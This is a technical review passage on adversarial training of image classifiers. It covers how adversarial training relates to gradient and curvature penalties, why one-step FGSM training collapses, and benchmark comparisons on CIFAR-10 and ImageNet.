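Classification with a linear score shows the same thing more clearly. Let the labels y be +1 and −1, and let the model decide by the sign of w·x + b. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁ and no more. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the worst loss is

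log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result. (Their printed formula multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label as well, which is right only for y = +1.)

If w = (3, −4), then ‖w‖₁ = 7. At a point with margin 2, the slope of the logistic loss has magnitude 0.119, so the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is 0.119 × 7, or about 0.834. The first-order formula therefore adds about 0.834ε to the clean loss.

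| ε | Margin after the attack | Exact adversarial loss | First-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.241 | 0.210 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.377 |

The approximation is tolerable at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.3 the attack pushes the point across the decision boundary, and the gradient penalty accounts for only about two fifths of the rise in the loss. The score is linear, so all of this error comes from the curvature of the logistic loss. Because the logistic loss is convex, the first-order approximation always underestimates the loss for a model of this kind.

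The ℓ1 norm of the weights also appears in ℓ1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that weight decay adds this penalty outside the loss, so its size doesn't depend on the margin, whereas the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss, so its effect shrinks as the model becomes confident. With ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 7, the first-order adversarial penalty is 0.35 at margin 0, 0.083 at margin 2 and 0.005 at margin 5. Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.7 in all three cases.

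Adversarial training and weight decay can even push the weights in opposite directions. Doubling w and b changes none of the model's decisions, but it raises the margin from 2 to 4 and ‖w‖₁ from 7 to 14. The weight-decay term doubles from 0.7 to 1.4. The adversarial loss at ε = 0.1 falls from 0.241 to 0.072, because the attacked margin was positive and doubling makes it larger. At ε = 0.3 the attacked margin was negative, and the adversarial loss rises from 0.744 to 0.798. Adversarial training thus discourages large weights only if the attack already succeeds at enough of the training points. Otherwise, scaling up the weights lowers the loss, and adversarial training actually controls the ratio of the margin to ‖w‖₁, which is the ℓ∞ distance from the point to the decision boundary (here 2/7, or 0.286).

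Weight decay also overestimates the harm a perturbation can do to models with many classes or layers, because it penalises every weight as if one perturbation could exploit all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

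With small enough budgets, though, adversarial training under ℓ∞ can set a weight to exactly zero when its true value is zero, as the lasso (linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty) does. Xie and Huo found this for linear regression, logistic regression and other models with linear scores. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, the probability of an exact zero is positive in the limit of large n. Adversarial training under ℓ2 does not have this effect.

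### A budget shared across the training set

An exact equivalence with a plain norm penalty does exist for linear classifiers, but the attacker has to play by different rules. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for margins above 1 and rises in a straight line below that. Their attacker has one budget c for the entire training set and may divide it among the examples in any way. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then for any weights

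worst total hinge loss = clean total hinge loss + c‖w‖∗.

The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so perturbations with a total size of c can add at most c‖w‖∗ to the loss. Some example is always on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss is on its sloping part, so an attacker can add exactly c‖w‖∗ by putting the whole perturbation on that example. A standard support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss plus a norm penalty, therefore also minimises the worst-case hinge loss under these perturbations. Xu and colleagues used this to argue that such penalties help on new data because they make the classifier robust.

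The equality fails in ordinary adversarial training because each example has its own budget. Suppose ‖w‖₁ is 7 and three training points have margins 3, 1.2 and −0.5. Their hinge losses are 0, 0 and 1.5. An attacker with a shared ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 uses all of it on the third point and raises the total loss from 1.5 to 3.6, an increase of 0.3 × 7. If the attacker can instead use up to 0.1 on each point, the losses become 0, 0.5 and 2.2, for a total of 2.7. The first point's margin stays above 1, so its loss stays at 0, and the second point's loss starts to rise only once its margin falls below 1. As with the logistic loss, the penalty disappears for points that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin.

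*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) quotes a similar identity for linear regression as background. If the perturbation limit applies to the dataset as a whole, the worst-case root-mean-square error equals the clean error plus a constant times a norm of the weights. Shaham and colleagues list older related results from statistics. For example, the lasso minimises the worst-case error when an adversary can corrupt each column of the data table by a bounded amount. These results are exact for any perturbation limit, but they all concern models whose score has the same slope everywhere. In such models, penalising the weights is equivalent to penalising the slope, which is not true of a deep network.

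### Networks that are linear in pieces

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions. Within each region, no unit switches on or off, so the class scores (logits) are a linear function of the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) used this in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* to prove an equivalence for deep networks.

The penalty in their theorem applies to the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value. Its operator norm is the largest output change that an input change of size one can produce:

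‖J‖ₚ,q = max of ‖Jv‖q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1.

If every input within the budget lies in the same linear region as x, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ. The largest such change has size ε‖J‖ₚ,q, so adding this maximum to the training loss is the same as adding a multiple of the operator norm.

The theorem itself is about the algorithms. A standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling each time. PGD does something very similar, because each step runs the input forward through the network and the gradient back. Roth and colleagues proved that the two procedures coincide under these conditions:

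- the whole budget fits inside one linear region;
- the step size of PGD goes to infinity, so that each step forgets the previous position and keeps only the new direction;
- the attacker maximises the distance between the clean and the attacked logits, not the cross-entropy;
- both norms are ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

For some of these norm pairs, including ℓ∞ perturbations with ℓ2 output changes, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In those cases the theorem equates two approximate searches, both of which may return less than the true maximum.

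The condition on the attacker's loss matters most for treating adversarial training as a smoothness penalty. With cross-entropy, the input gradient is the transpose of J, the Jacobian of the logits, multiplied by the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. This difference is close to zero when the model is confident and right, so the input gradient can be small even where the logits are steep. The operator norm of J does not depend on the label, so it stays large where the logits are steep, however confident the model is. It also covers every direction in which the logits could move, while the input gradient covers only the one set by the loss. Roth and colleagues use this to explain why gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training protect poorly against attacks with many steps. Their explanation fits the white-box weakness that Ross and Doshi-Velez found, although curvature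 is a competing explanation.

Formally, the theorem applies only to small budgets, since linear regions in a trained network can be very small. Roth and colleagues argue that it holds approximately whenever J stays nearly constant within the budget, even if the perturbation crosses several regions. On CIFAR-10 they measured how far the features in a network's last hidden layer deviated from their linear approximation. The deviation stayed small up to about the size of the training budget in adversarially trained networks, but not in ordinary ones. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the end of adversarial training than to its early stages. Adversarial training also enlarged the linear regions around test images, but not around random points in the input space.

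### A penalty on the decision boundary

Bungert and colleagues found an equivalence that needs no small budget and no linearity. It concerns classifiers with two classes and counts mistakes directly, so the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A classifier is then just a set A, containing the inputs that receive label 1. An attacker defeats it at an input in two situations. Either the classifier is wrong there already, or it is right but some input within the budget receives the other label. Therefore

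error under attack = clean error + the probability that an input is correctly classified but less than ε away from the other side of the boundary.

Bungert and colleagues write the second term as ε times a "nonlocal perimeter" of A. The name fits because the term is the probability that an input falls in a thin strip along the boundary. If inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and the classifier is right everywhere, a straight boundary from top to bottom has 2% of inputs within 0.01 of it. A gently winding boundary twice as long has about 4%. A boundary through a region with no data adds nothing to the term, whatever its length.

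The identity follows almost directly from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any ε, any data distribution and any distance measure. In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues from the introduction, the two terms are 0 and 1 for the classifier that follows the stripes, and ½ and 0 for the classifier that always predicts "positive" and so has no boundary.

This involves no gradient. The output of such a classifier is flat except at the boundary, where it jumps, so its input gradient is zero or undefined. Adversarial training here controls where the boundary runs and how long it is, but doesn't limit how abruptly the output changes there. Bungert and colleagues show that it also rounds off the boundary. With straight-line distance, for every ε there is an optimal classifier whose boundary has no corners, even if the best classifier without an attacker has a ragged one.

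A gradient penalty reappears if the classifier may give answers between 0 and 1. Let the output be u(x), and let the loss be the distance between u(x) and the label. Bungert and colleagues prove that the penalty is then the average of the largest change towards the wrong answer that the attacker can cause in u, and that thresholding an optimal u at a suitable value gives an optimal binary classifier. If u is smooth and ε is small, this largest change is about ε times the dual norm of the gradient of u. For this loss, the boundary penalty and the gradient penalty are therefore two forms of the same quantity, though the gradient form requires a small ε.

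The result describes the optimum over all possible classifiers, but a real network can draw only some boundaries, and it trains on cross-entropy, for which the clean identity does not hold. Within its own setting, though, the perimeter view can show whether the solutions agree as well as the objectives, a question the first-order expansion leaves open. Bungert and Stinson studied what happens as ε goes to zero, assuming that the densities of the two classes are bounded and not too irregular and that together they leave no part of the input space empty. The nonlocal perimeter then converges to an ordinary one that measures the boundary's length (or area, in higher dimensions), weighting each piece by how much data lies around it. Under some further conditions, the optimal classifiers also converge, and adversarial training with a vanishing budget selects a classifier with the shortest weighted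 boundary among those with the fewest clean errors.

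## What changes when perturbations are not tiny?

The first-order formula leaves out a remainder, which can be much larger than the gradient penalty at ordinary perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A network can then have a small input gradient at every training image and still be easy to fool. Adversarial training with many-step attacks avoids this because it also makes the loss more linear around each image. One-step training sometimes makes the loss less linear, and the network can lose all its robustness within one pass through the data.

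### How curvature brings mistakes closer

The next term in the expansion uses H, the Hessian of the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Doubling the perturbation δ doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term.

A point with a small loss gradient can be closer to a mistake than a point with a larger one if the loss curves upward. Suppose a two-class model with a single input gives the correct class a probability of 82%, so the loss is about 0.193. The model's answer changes when that probability falls below one half, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, so the loss has to rise by 0.5. If the slope is 0.1 and the loss is a straight line, the input has to move by 5. With the same slope and a curvature of 100, a move of r raises the loss by 0.1r + 50r², so a move of 0.099 is enough. At another point with the same loss, a slope of 2 and no curvature, the input has to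 move by 0.25.

A gradient penalty would barely help at the first point, because cutting the slope from 0.1 to zero moves the nearest mistake only from 0.099 to 0.1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved bounds for inputs with many dimensions. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which they assume is not negative, and u the unit vector along which the loss curves that much. If the loss is exactly quadratic near x, the smallest perturbation r that fools the model satisfies

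(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (a/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/a²) − 1),

where a = |⟨g, u⟩| and all norms are ℓ2. The lower bound covers the worst case, in which the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The upper bound is the distance an attacker needs when moving only along u. Both bounds rise with c and fall as the curvature or the gradient grows.

As the curvature goes to zero, the lower bound approaches c/‖g‖, the first-order answer. As the gradient goes to zero, both bounds approach √(2c/ν). Shrinking the gradient therefore cannot move the nearest mistake beyond that distance, which is 0.1 in the example.

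The two bounds coincide when g and u point the same way. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average absolute cosine between them was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. So the bounds are fairly tight for the robust network and looser for the ordinary one.

### What adversarial training does to curvature

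To isolate the effect of adversarial examples, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from an ordinary ResNet-18 and trained it for 20 more epochs on examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. They then estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 random test images. They did this by comparing gradients a small but finite distance apart, because the gradients of a ReLU network's logits change only at the boundaries between linear regions.

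The extra training sharply reduced the curvature of the loss and raised accuracy against 20-step PGD at ε = 4/255 from 0.2% to 56.9%. Simple attacks also became almost as effective as elaborate ones, because when the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient points to about the best perturbation.

Lower curvature might still be only a by-product of whatever makes the network robust. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, with a method they called CURE. It adds a multiple of

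‖∇ₓL(x + hd) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

to the clean loss, where d is the sign of the input gradient scaled to length one and h is a small distance. The penalty is large when the gradient changes over that distance. CURE needs two backward passes per step, while strong adversarial training needs around ten. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, again with 20 steps of PGD:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
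|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. Masked gradients do not seem to explain this, since the larger network was 41.1% accurate under 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% accurate under an attack that uses no gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap came from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

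They concluded that lower curvature causes the robustness and is not a by-product. The experiment supports smoothness in a broad sense, but it does not separate the effect of curvature from that of slope. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), a short preprint, reports the average ℓ2 norm of the input gradient in several CIFAR-10 networks. It was 0.012 for a CURE network, 0.020 for a network trained with PGD at 8/255, and between 0.07 and 0.25 for undefended ones. The CURE network therefore had smaller gradients than the PGD-trained one, even though CURE's penalty does not include the size of the gradient.

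### Confidence can hide a steep slope

As mentioned earlier, a small loss gradient can also mean only that the model is confident, and the formula for the gradient shows why. Let s_k be the logit for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j). The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s_k is p_k for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct class y. The probabilities sum to one, so the chain rule gives

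∇ₓL = Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇ₓ(s_k − s_y).

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient the slope of its logit relative to the correct class's logit, multiplied by its probability. When the model is nearly certain of the right answer, these probabilities are all close to zero and so is the gradient, an effect called saturation.

With two classes, the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the gap between the logits. If the gap is 2 and falls by 20 for each unit that the input moves, the decision boundary is 0.1 away and the loss gradient has size 0.119 × 20, or about 2.4. Multiplying every logit by 5 raises the gap to 10 and its slope to 100, so the boundary is still 0.1 away and no decision changes. But the wrong class's probability falls to 0.000045, and the loss gradient falls to 0.0045.

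The Hessian at that point is also misleading. The curvature there is only about 0.45, and putting both numbers into the bounds above gives a distance of 1.7 to the nearest mistake, which is 17 times the true distance. The loss stays flat near the point and then bends sharply, so no quadratic fitted at the point can predict the bend.

Results from Gomes fit this pattern. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs had an average gradient norm of 0.25 and was 3% accurate under FGSM at 8/255, while one trained for 100 epochs had a norm of 0.07 and was 43% accurate. Both were 0% accurate under PGD. Saturation is a likely reason, because longer training usually makes a network more confident.

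Saturation is one of many causes of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on broken gradients. Some of the seven used operations without a useful derivative, some added randomness, and some passed the input through so many steps that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

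Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking. A defence may be masking gradients if a single-step attack beats one with many steps, or if an attacker who can't use the gradient beats one who can. Other signs are that a larger budget doesn't make attacks succeed more often, or that attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on the perturbation. They believed that PGD adversarial training did not rely on masking, and their attacks did not refute the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had reported for it.

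### Straightening the loss across the whole budget

Since a flat loss at the data point proves little, a better measure covers everything the attacker can reach. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used the largest error that the first-order approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩|.

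In the saturated example, γ is 0.69 at a budget of 0.1, so it reflects the bend that the gradient and the Hessian do not. The remainder R from the first-order formula is never larger than γ. When γ is small, adversarial training therefore has nearly the same objective as a gradient penalty, even when the budget is not tiny.

Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 while training networks against PGD with different numbers of steps. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Many-step training therefore does much to create the conditions under which adversarial training resembles a gradient penalty, whereas a network trained with one step can violate them badly.

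They then built a training penalty from the same quantity, called the local linearity regulariser. It minimises

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|⟨g, δ*⟩|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is most wrong, and λ and μ are weights. The last term penalises the slope in that direction.

Qin and colleagues argued that the slope term is partly redundant, and a short argument shows why. Take a step of size ε against the sign of the gradient. The linear approximation predicts a loss of L(x) − ε‖g‖₁, but the true loss can't be negative, so

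ε‖g‖₁ ≤ L(x) + γ(ε, x).

The loss can't be steep where it is low and nearly linear. This may also explain why the CURE network had such small gradients. In practice, the gradient term still helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

Qin and colleagues' regulariser set a record on ImageNet in 2019, with 47% accuracy at ε = 4/255 under a strong white-box attack, and it trained five times faster than adversarial training. They also compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same WideResNet. Under their second-strongest attack, the regularised network reached 55.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. Under the strongest attack, accuracy fell to 52.8% for the regularised network and 49.8% for the adversarially trained one.

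These results are good evidence that a loss that is nearly linear with a small slope is enough for robustness, but weaker evidence that training on attacked inputs is unnecessary, because computing the regulariser also involves searching within the perturbation budget for a bad perturbation and using the loss there.

### Why one-step training collapses

Training with FGSM can fail suddenly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

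FGSM training lowers the loss only where the FGSM step lands. If the loss is nearly straight between the image and that point, a low loss there requires a small gradient. But if the loss can bend, it may climb steeply next to the image, peak, and fall before the step ends. Training then no longer penalises the gradient, which can grow. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction in collapsed networks and found this sharp rise followed by a rapid fall.

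In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy was low at a step of 2/255 but high at 6/255, so the smaller perturbation did more harm. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to withstand perturbations of particular sizes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the direction of the gradient at an image was almost unrelated to its direction nearby.

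Alignment depends only on the gradient's direction, so a loss can be curved and still have high alignment. One-step training fails when curvature changes the gradient's direction. In the small model with output 3x₁ − 4x₂, the loss is curved, but only the gradient's length changes as the input moves within the budget of 0.1, so alignment is 1 and FGSM still finds the best perturbation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters can collapse. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. The noise switched many ReLU units on, which changed the gradient's direction. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

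### Random starts and GradAlign

An earlier remedy started FGSM from a random point within the budget. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, this only raises the largest budget at which training works from 6/255 to 9/255. They argued that the random start helps mainly by shortening the average perturbation, because the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with the random start.

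Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, disputed that explanation. They added noise to the image itself and then took a full FGSM step, so the noise could not shorten the perturbation. At 16/255, the resulting network was 29.4% accurate under PGD, compared with 0% without noise. Standard ways of varying the training images, such as blending two of them, did not prevent the collapse. Niu and colleagues agreed with the other group about what goes wrong, but attributed the success of noise to better local linearity.

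Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed to protect local linearity directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a multiple of

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

to the FGSM training loss, where η is random noise within the budget. Making the gradient smaller does nothing to reduce this term. GradAlign therefore isn't a gradient penalty, but it keeps the gradient's direction steady enough for FGSM training to act like one. In their experiments, it prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It also made FGSM training about three times slower because it needs double backpropagation.

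*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, a budget at which it had originally worked. GradAlign's success may depend on details of the training recipe.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training settings. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign was 48.0% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights, and took 80% as long to train. Several newer one-step methods reached about 50% in less than half the time of PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, GradAlign was slower and less robust than PGD training.

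### Newer explanations of the collapse

Loss of local linearity describes the collapsed network well, but it doesn't fully explain why training produces one. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights and a running average of them every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout.

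Pan then moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. The training loss therefore creates almost no pressure toward or away from the robust weights. Saturation may contribute, because enlarging the logit gaps changes no clean prediction and makes the loss gradient vanish.

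Pan reset the weights to their average whenever robustness dropped on held-out images. With this reset, the collapse did not last in any run, and the network reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But the reset works only with extra penalties that keep the logits for clean and attacked images close. It fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

This account is compatible with the earlier one. Pan found that the FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Teymourian and colleagues found a similar early warning by comparing the input gradient before and after the FGSM step. They showed that for small steps this comparison measures the part of the curvature that changes the gradient's direction. In one run, the warning came about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The comparison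 adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients. Their method also uses it to adjust the step size.

Zhao and colleagues propose a different cause. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the input that triggers a chosen answer. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a pattern specific to each class, and the network learns to predict the label from it. Discouraging perturbations from resembling the average for their class prevented the collapse, which supports this view. But the perturbations that collapsed networks produced for different classes overlapped almost completely, so any such pattern must be weak. The explanation also does not rule out lost linearity, because a network that responds to the perturbation in this way must have a loss that is nonlinear between the clean image and the attacked one.

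*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that collapsed networks almost completely lose the features that several classes share. This loss may be a symptom of the collapse, since the measurements compare networks before and after it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) avoids the collapse by adapting the norm of the attack during training. A version with added noise and a consistency term reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

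### Could a collapse explain the large gradients of 2018?

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their FGSM-trained networks had input gradients about as large as those of ordinary networks. A collapse could have caused this. Gomes measured average gradient norms of 0.40 and 0.74 in two collapsed FGSM networks, larger than in any of the undefended networks. An FGSM network that had not collapsed had a norm of 0.024, close to the 0.020 from PGD training.

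Ross and Doshi-Velez did not attack their FGSM-trained networks with PGD, which would have exposed a collapse, so we can only infer that these networks may have collapsed. Their training had some of the risk factors, including a large perturbation budget of 0.3 and a single step with no random start. Their small size would not have protected them, since even a network with four filters can collapse. The FGSM-trained networks also held up best against white-box FGSM, as collapsed networks would.

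Other details make a collapse less certain. Ross and Doshi-Velez gave half the weight to the loss on clean images and computed attacks from the predicted label, and both choices may have offered some protection. Most of the evidence on collapse comes from colour photographs, while two of their three datasets consist of simple characters. Their networks also resisted FGSM examples transferred from other networks, and it is unclear whether a collapsed network would. Running PGD on the original networks, or measuring their gradient alignment, would show whether they had collapsed.

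## Can a gradient penalty replace adversarial training?

If adversarial training works by penalising the input gradient, then adding that penalty to ordinary training, without adversarial images, should make a network about as robust. Equal robustness would show that shrinking the gradient is enough, though adversarial training might still reach the same accuracy by a different mechanism. Lower robustness is harder to interpret, because gradient descent may be bad at minimising the penalty. Experiments have produced both results, depending largely on the perturbation budget and the network's activation function.

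### A near-perfect match at a small budget

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the most direct version of this test. They trained many copies of a small ReLU network on CIFAR-10, varying the method and its strength. Two methods penalise the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. Two others average the loss on clean images with the loss after a one-step attack, under the matching ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. They also tried seven-step PGD training and an older penalty, the cross-Lipschitz regulariser, which acts on the slopes of the network's outputs instead of its loss. For each network they measured the average gradient norm, the clean accuracy and the vulnerability, which is the share of images whose predicted class a PGD attack could change.

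To first order, a gradient penalty with weight ε/2 has the same effect as training on an even mixture of clean images and images attacked with budget ε. The two methods should therefore agree at every value of ε, which is a stricter test than comparing their best results. When all three measurements were plotted against ε, the two methods gave nearly identical curves, and PGD training gave very similar ones. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted vulnerability against gradient norm, the networks fell close to a single curve regardless of training method, so a network's average gradient norm was nearly enough to predict how easy it was to fool.

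The choice of norm made little difference. With d input values, an ℓ2 budget of ε√d allows about the same change per pixel as an ℓ∞ budget of ε. After this rescaling, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties gave almost identical results, because the two norms of the gradient were nearly proportional across networks. Ross had found that the ℓ1 penalty tended to protect better against FGSM, so the two results differ slightly.

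However, the attack's budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. At 8/255, the curvature term is about six times as large relative to the gradient term. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the smoothness reading at small budgets, where a first-order account was most likely to succeed, but weak evidence about the budgets most researchers use.

### A wider gap at 8/255

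Finlay and Oberman tested the penalty at larger budgets, and they also derived a condition under which it guarantees robustness for a given image. They used a loss ℓ(x) equal to the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the correct class, so ℓ(x) is negative whenever the model is right. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which this loss can exceed its first-order approximation within the budget. No perturbation of size ε can fool the model at x if

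ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + ω(ε) ≤ −ℓ(x).

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6, the dual norm of the gradient is 5 and ε is 0.1. The slope can reduce the lead by 0.5, leaving 0.1 for approximation error. The image is safe if ω(0.1) is 0.05, but the guarantee fails if it is 0.2, even though the gradient is the same. Robustness therefore requires a large lead, a small gradient and a nearly linear loss, and a gradient penalty directly targets only the size of the gradient.

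Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, so their per-image bounds estimate robustness but do not certify it. A simpler bound based on the loss's overall Lipschitz constant was too loose to show that any image was robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

To make training affordable on large networks, they avoided double backpropagation. They took the direction d of the input gradient, scaled to length one, and penalised

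((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)²,

the squared slope of the training loss between the image and a point a distance h = 0.01 away. Against ℓ∞ attacks they used the gradient's signs, again scaled to length one. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values per image, this moves each value by only about 0.0002, so the penalty still depends almost entirely on the loss right next to the clean image.

They attacked each CIFAR-10 network in four ways, including one attack that uses no gradients, and counted an image as misclassified if any attack succeeded within the budget:

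| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty (squared ℓ1) | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 percentage points. That matches the comparison with the network trained at 2/255, which beat the penalised network on all three measures of accuracy. The network trained at 8/255 was 12.7 points more robust at that budget but 7.3 points less accurate on clean images.

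Finlay and Oberman trained a penalised ResNet-50 on ImageNet in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. Under attack at 2/255, the correct label stayed among the network's top five predictions for 47% of images, compared with 10% for an undefended network. At 8/255 the figures were 4% and 1%. They lacked the computing time to train an adversarially trained network for comparison, so this experiment shows only that the penalty works on a large dataset against small perturbations.

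Gomes penalised the derivatives of the logits in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and found a much bigger gap. At the strongest setting, the network was 63.5% accurate on clean images and 10.0% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. A PGD-trained network was better on both, at 66.0% and 27.5%. The penalised network did not seem to be masking its gradients, since PGD lowered its accuracy further than a gradient-free attack did.

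### Near parity on ImageNet

These results made gradient penalties look like a cheap but inferior substitute. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues challenged that view with Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. They started from an ordinary pretrained network and trained it for 100 epochs on clean images only, minimising

0.8 L(x) + 1.2 ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. (They also adjusted ε for the scaling of the pixel values.) For comparison, they used a leading adversarial training recipe with three-step PGD, starting from the same kind of pretrained network. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

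| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap is 0.4 points at the smallest budget and 4.5 at the largest, as expected if the penalty handles the first-order part of the attack but misses some of the rest. The two smaller gaps may understate the penalty's disadvantage, because a network adversarially trained at 1/255 or 2/255 might do better at those budgets. Beyond 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100-step PGD. The gap kept widening but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255, where both networks had close to zero accuracy.

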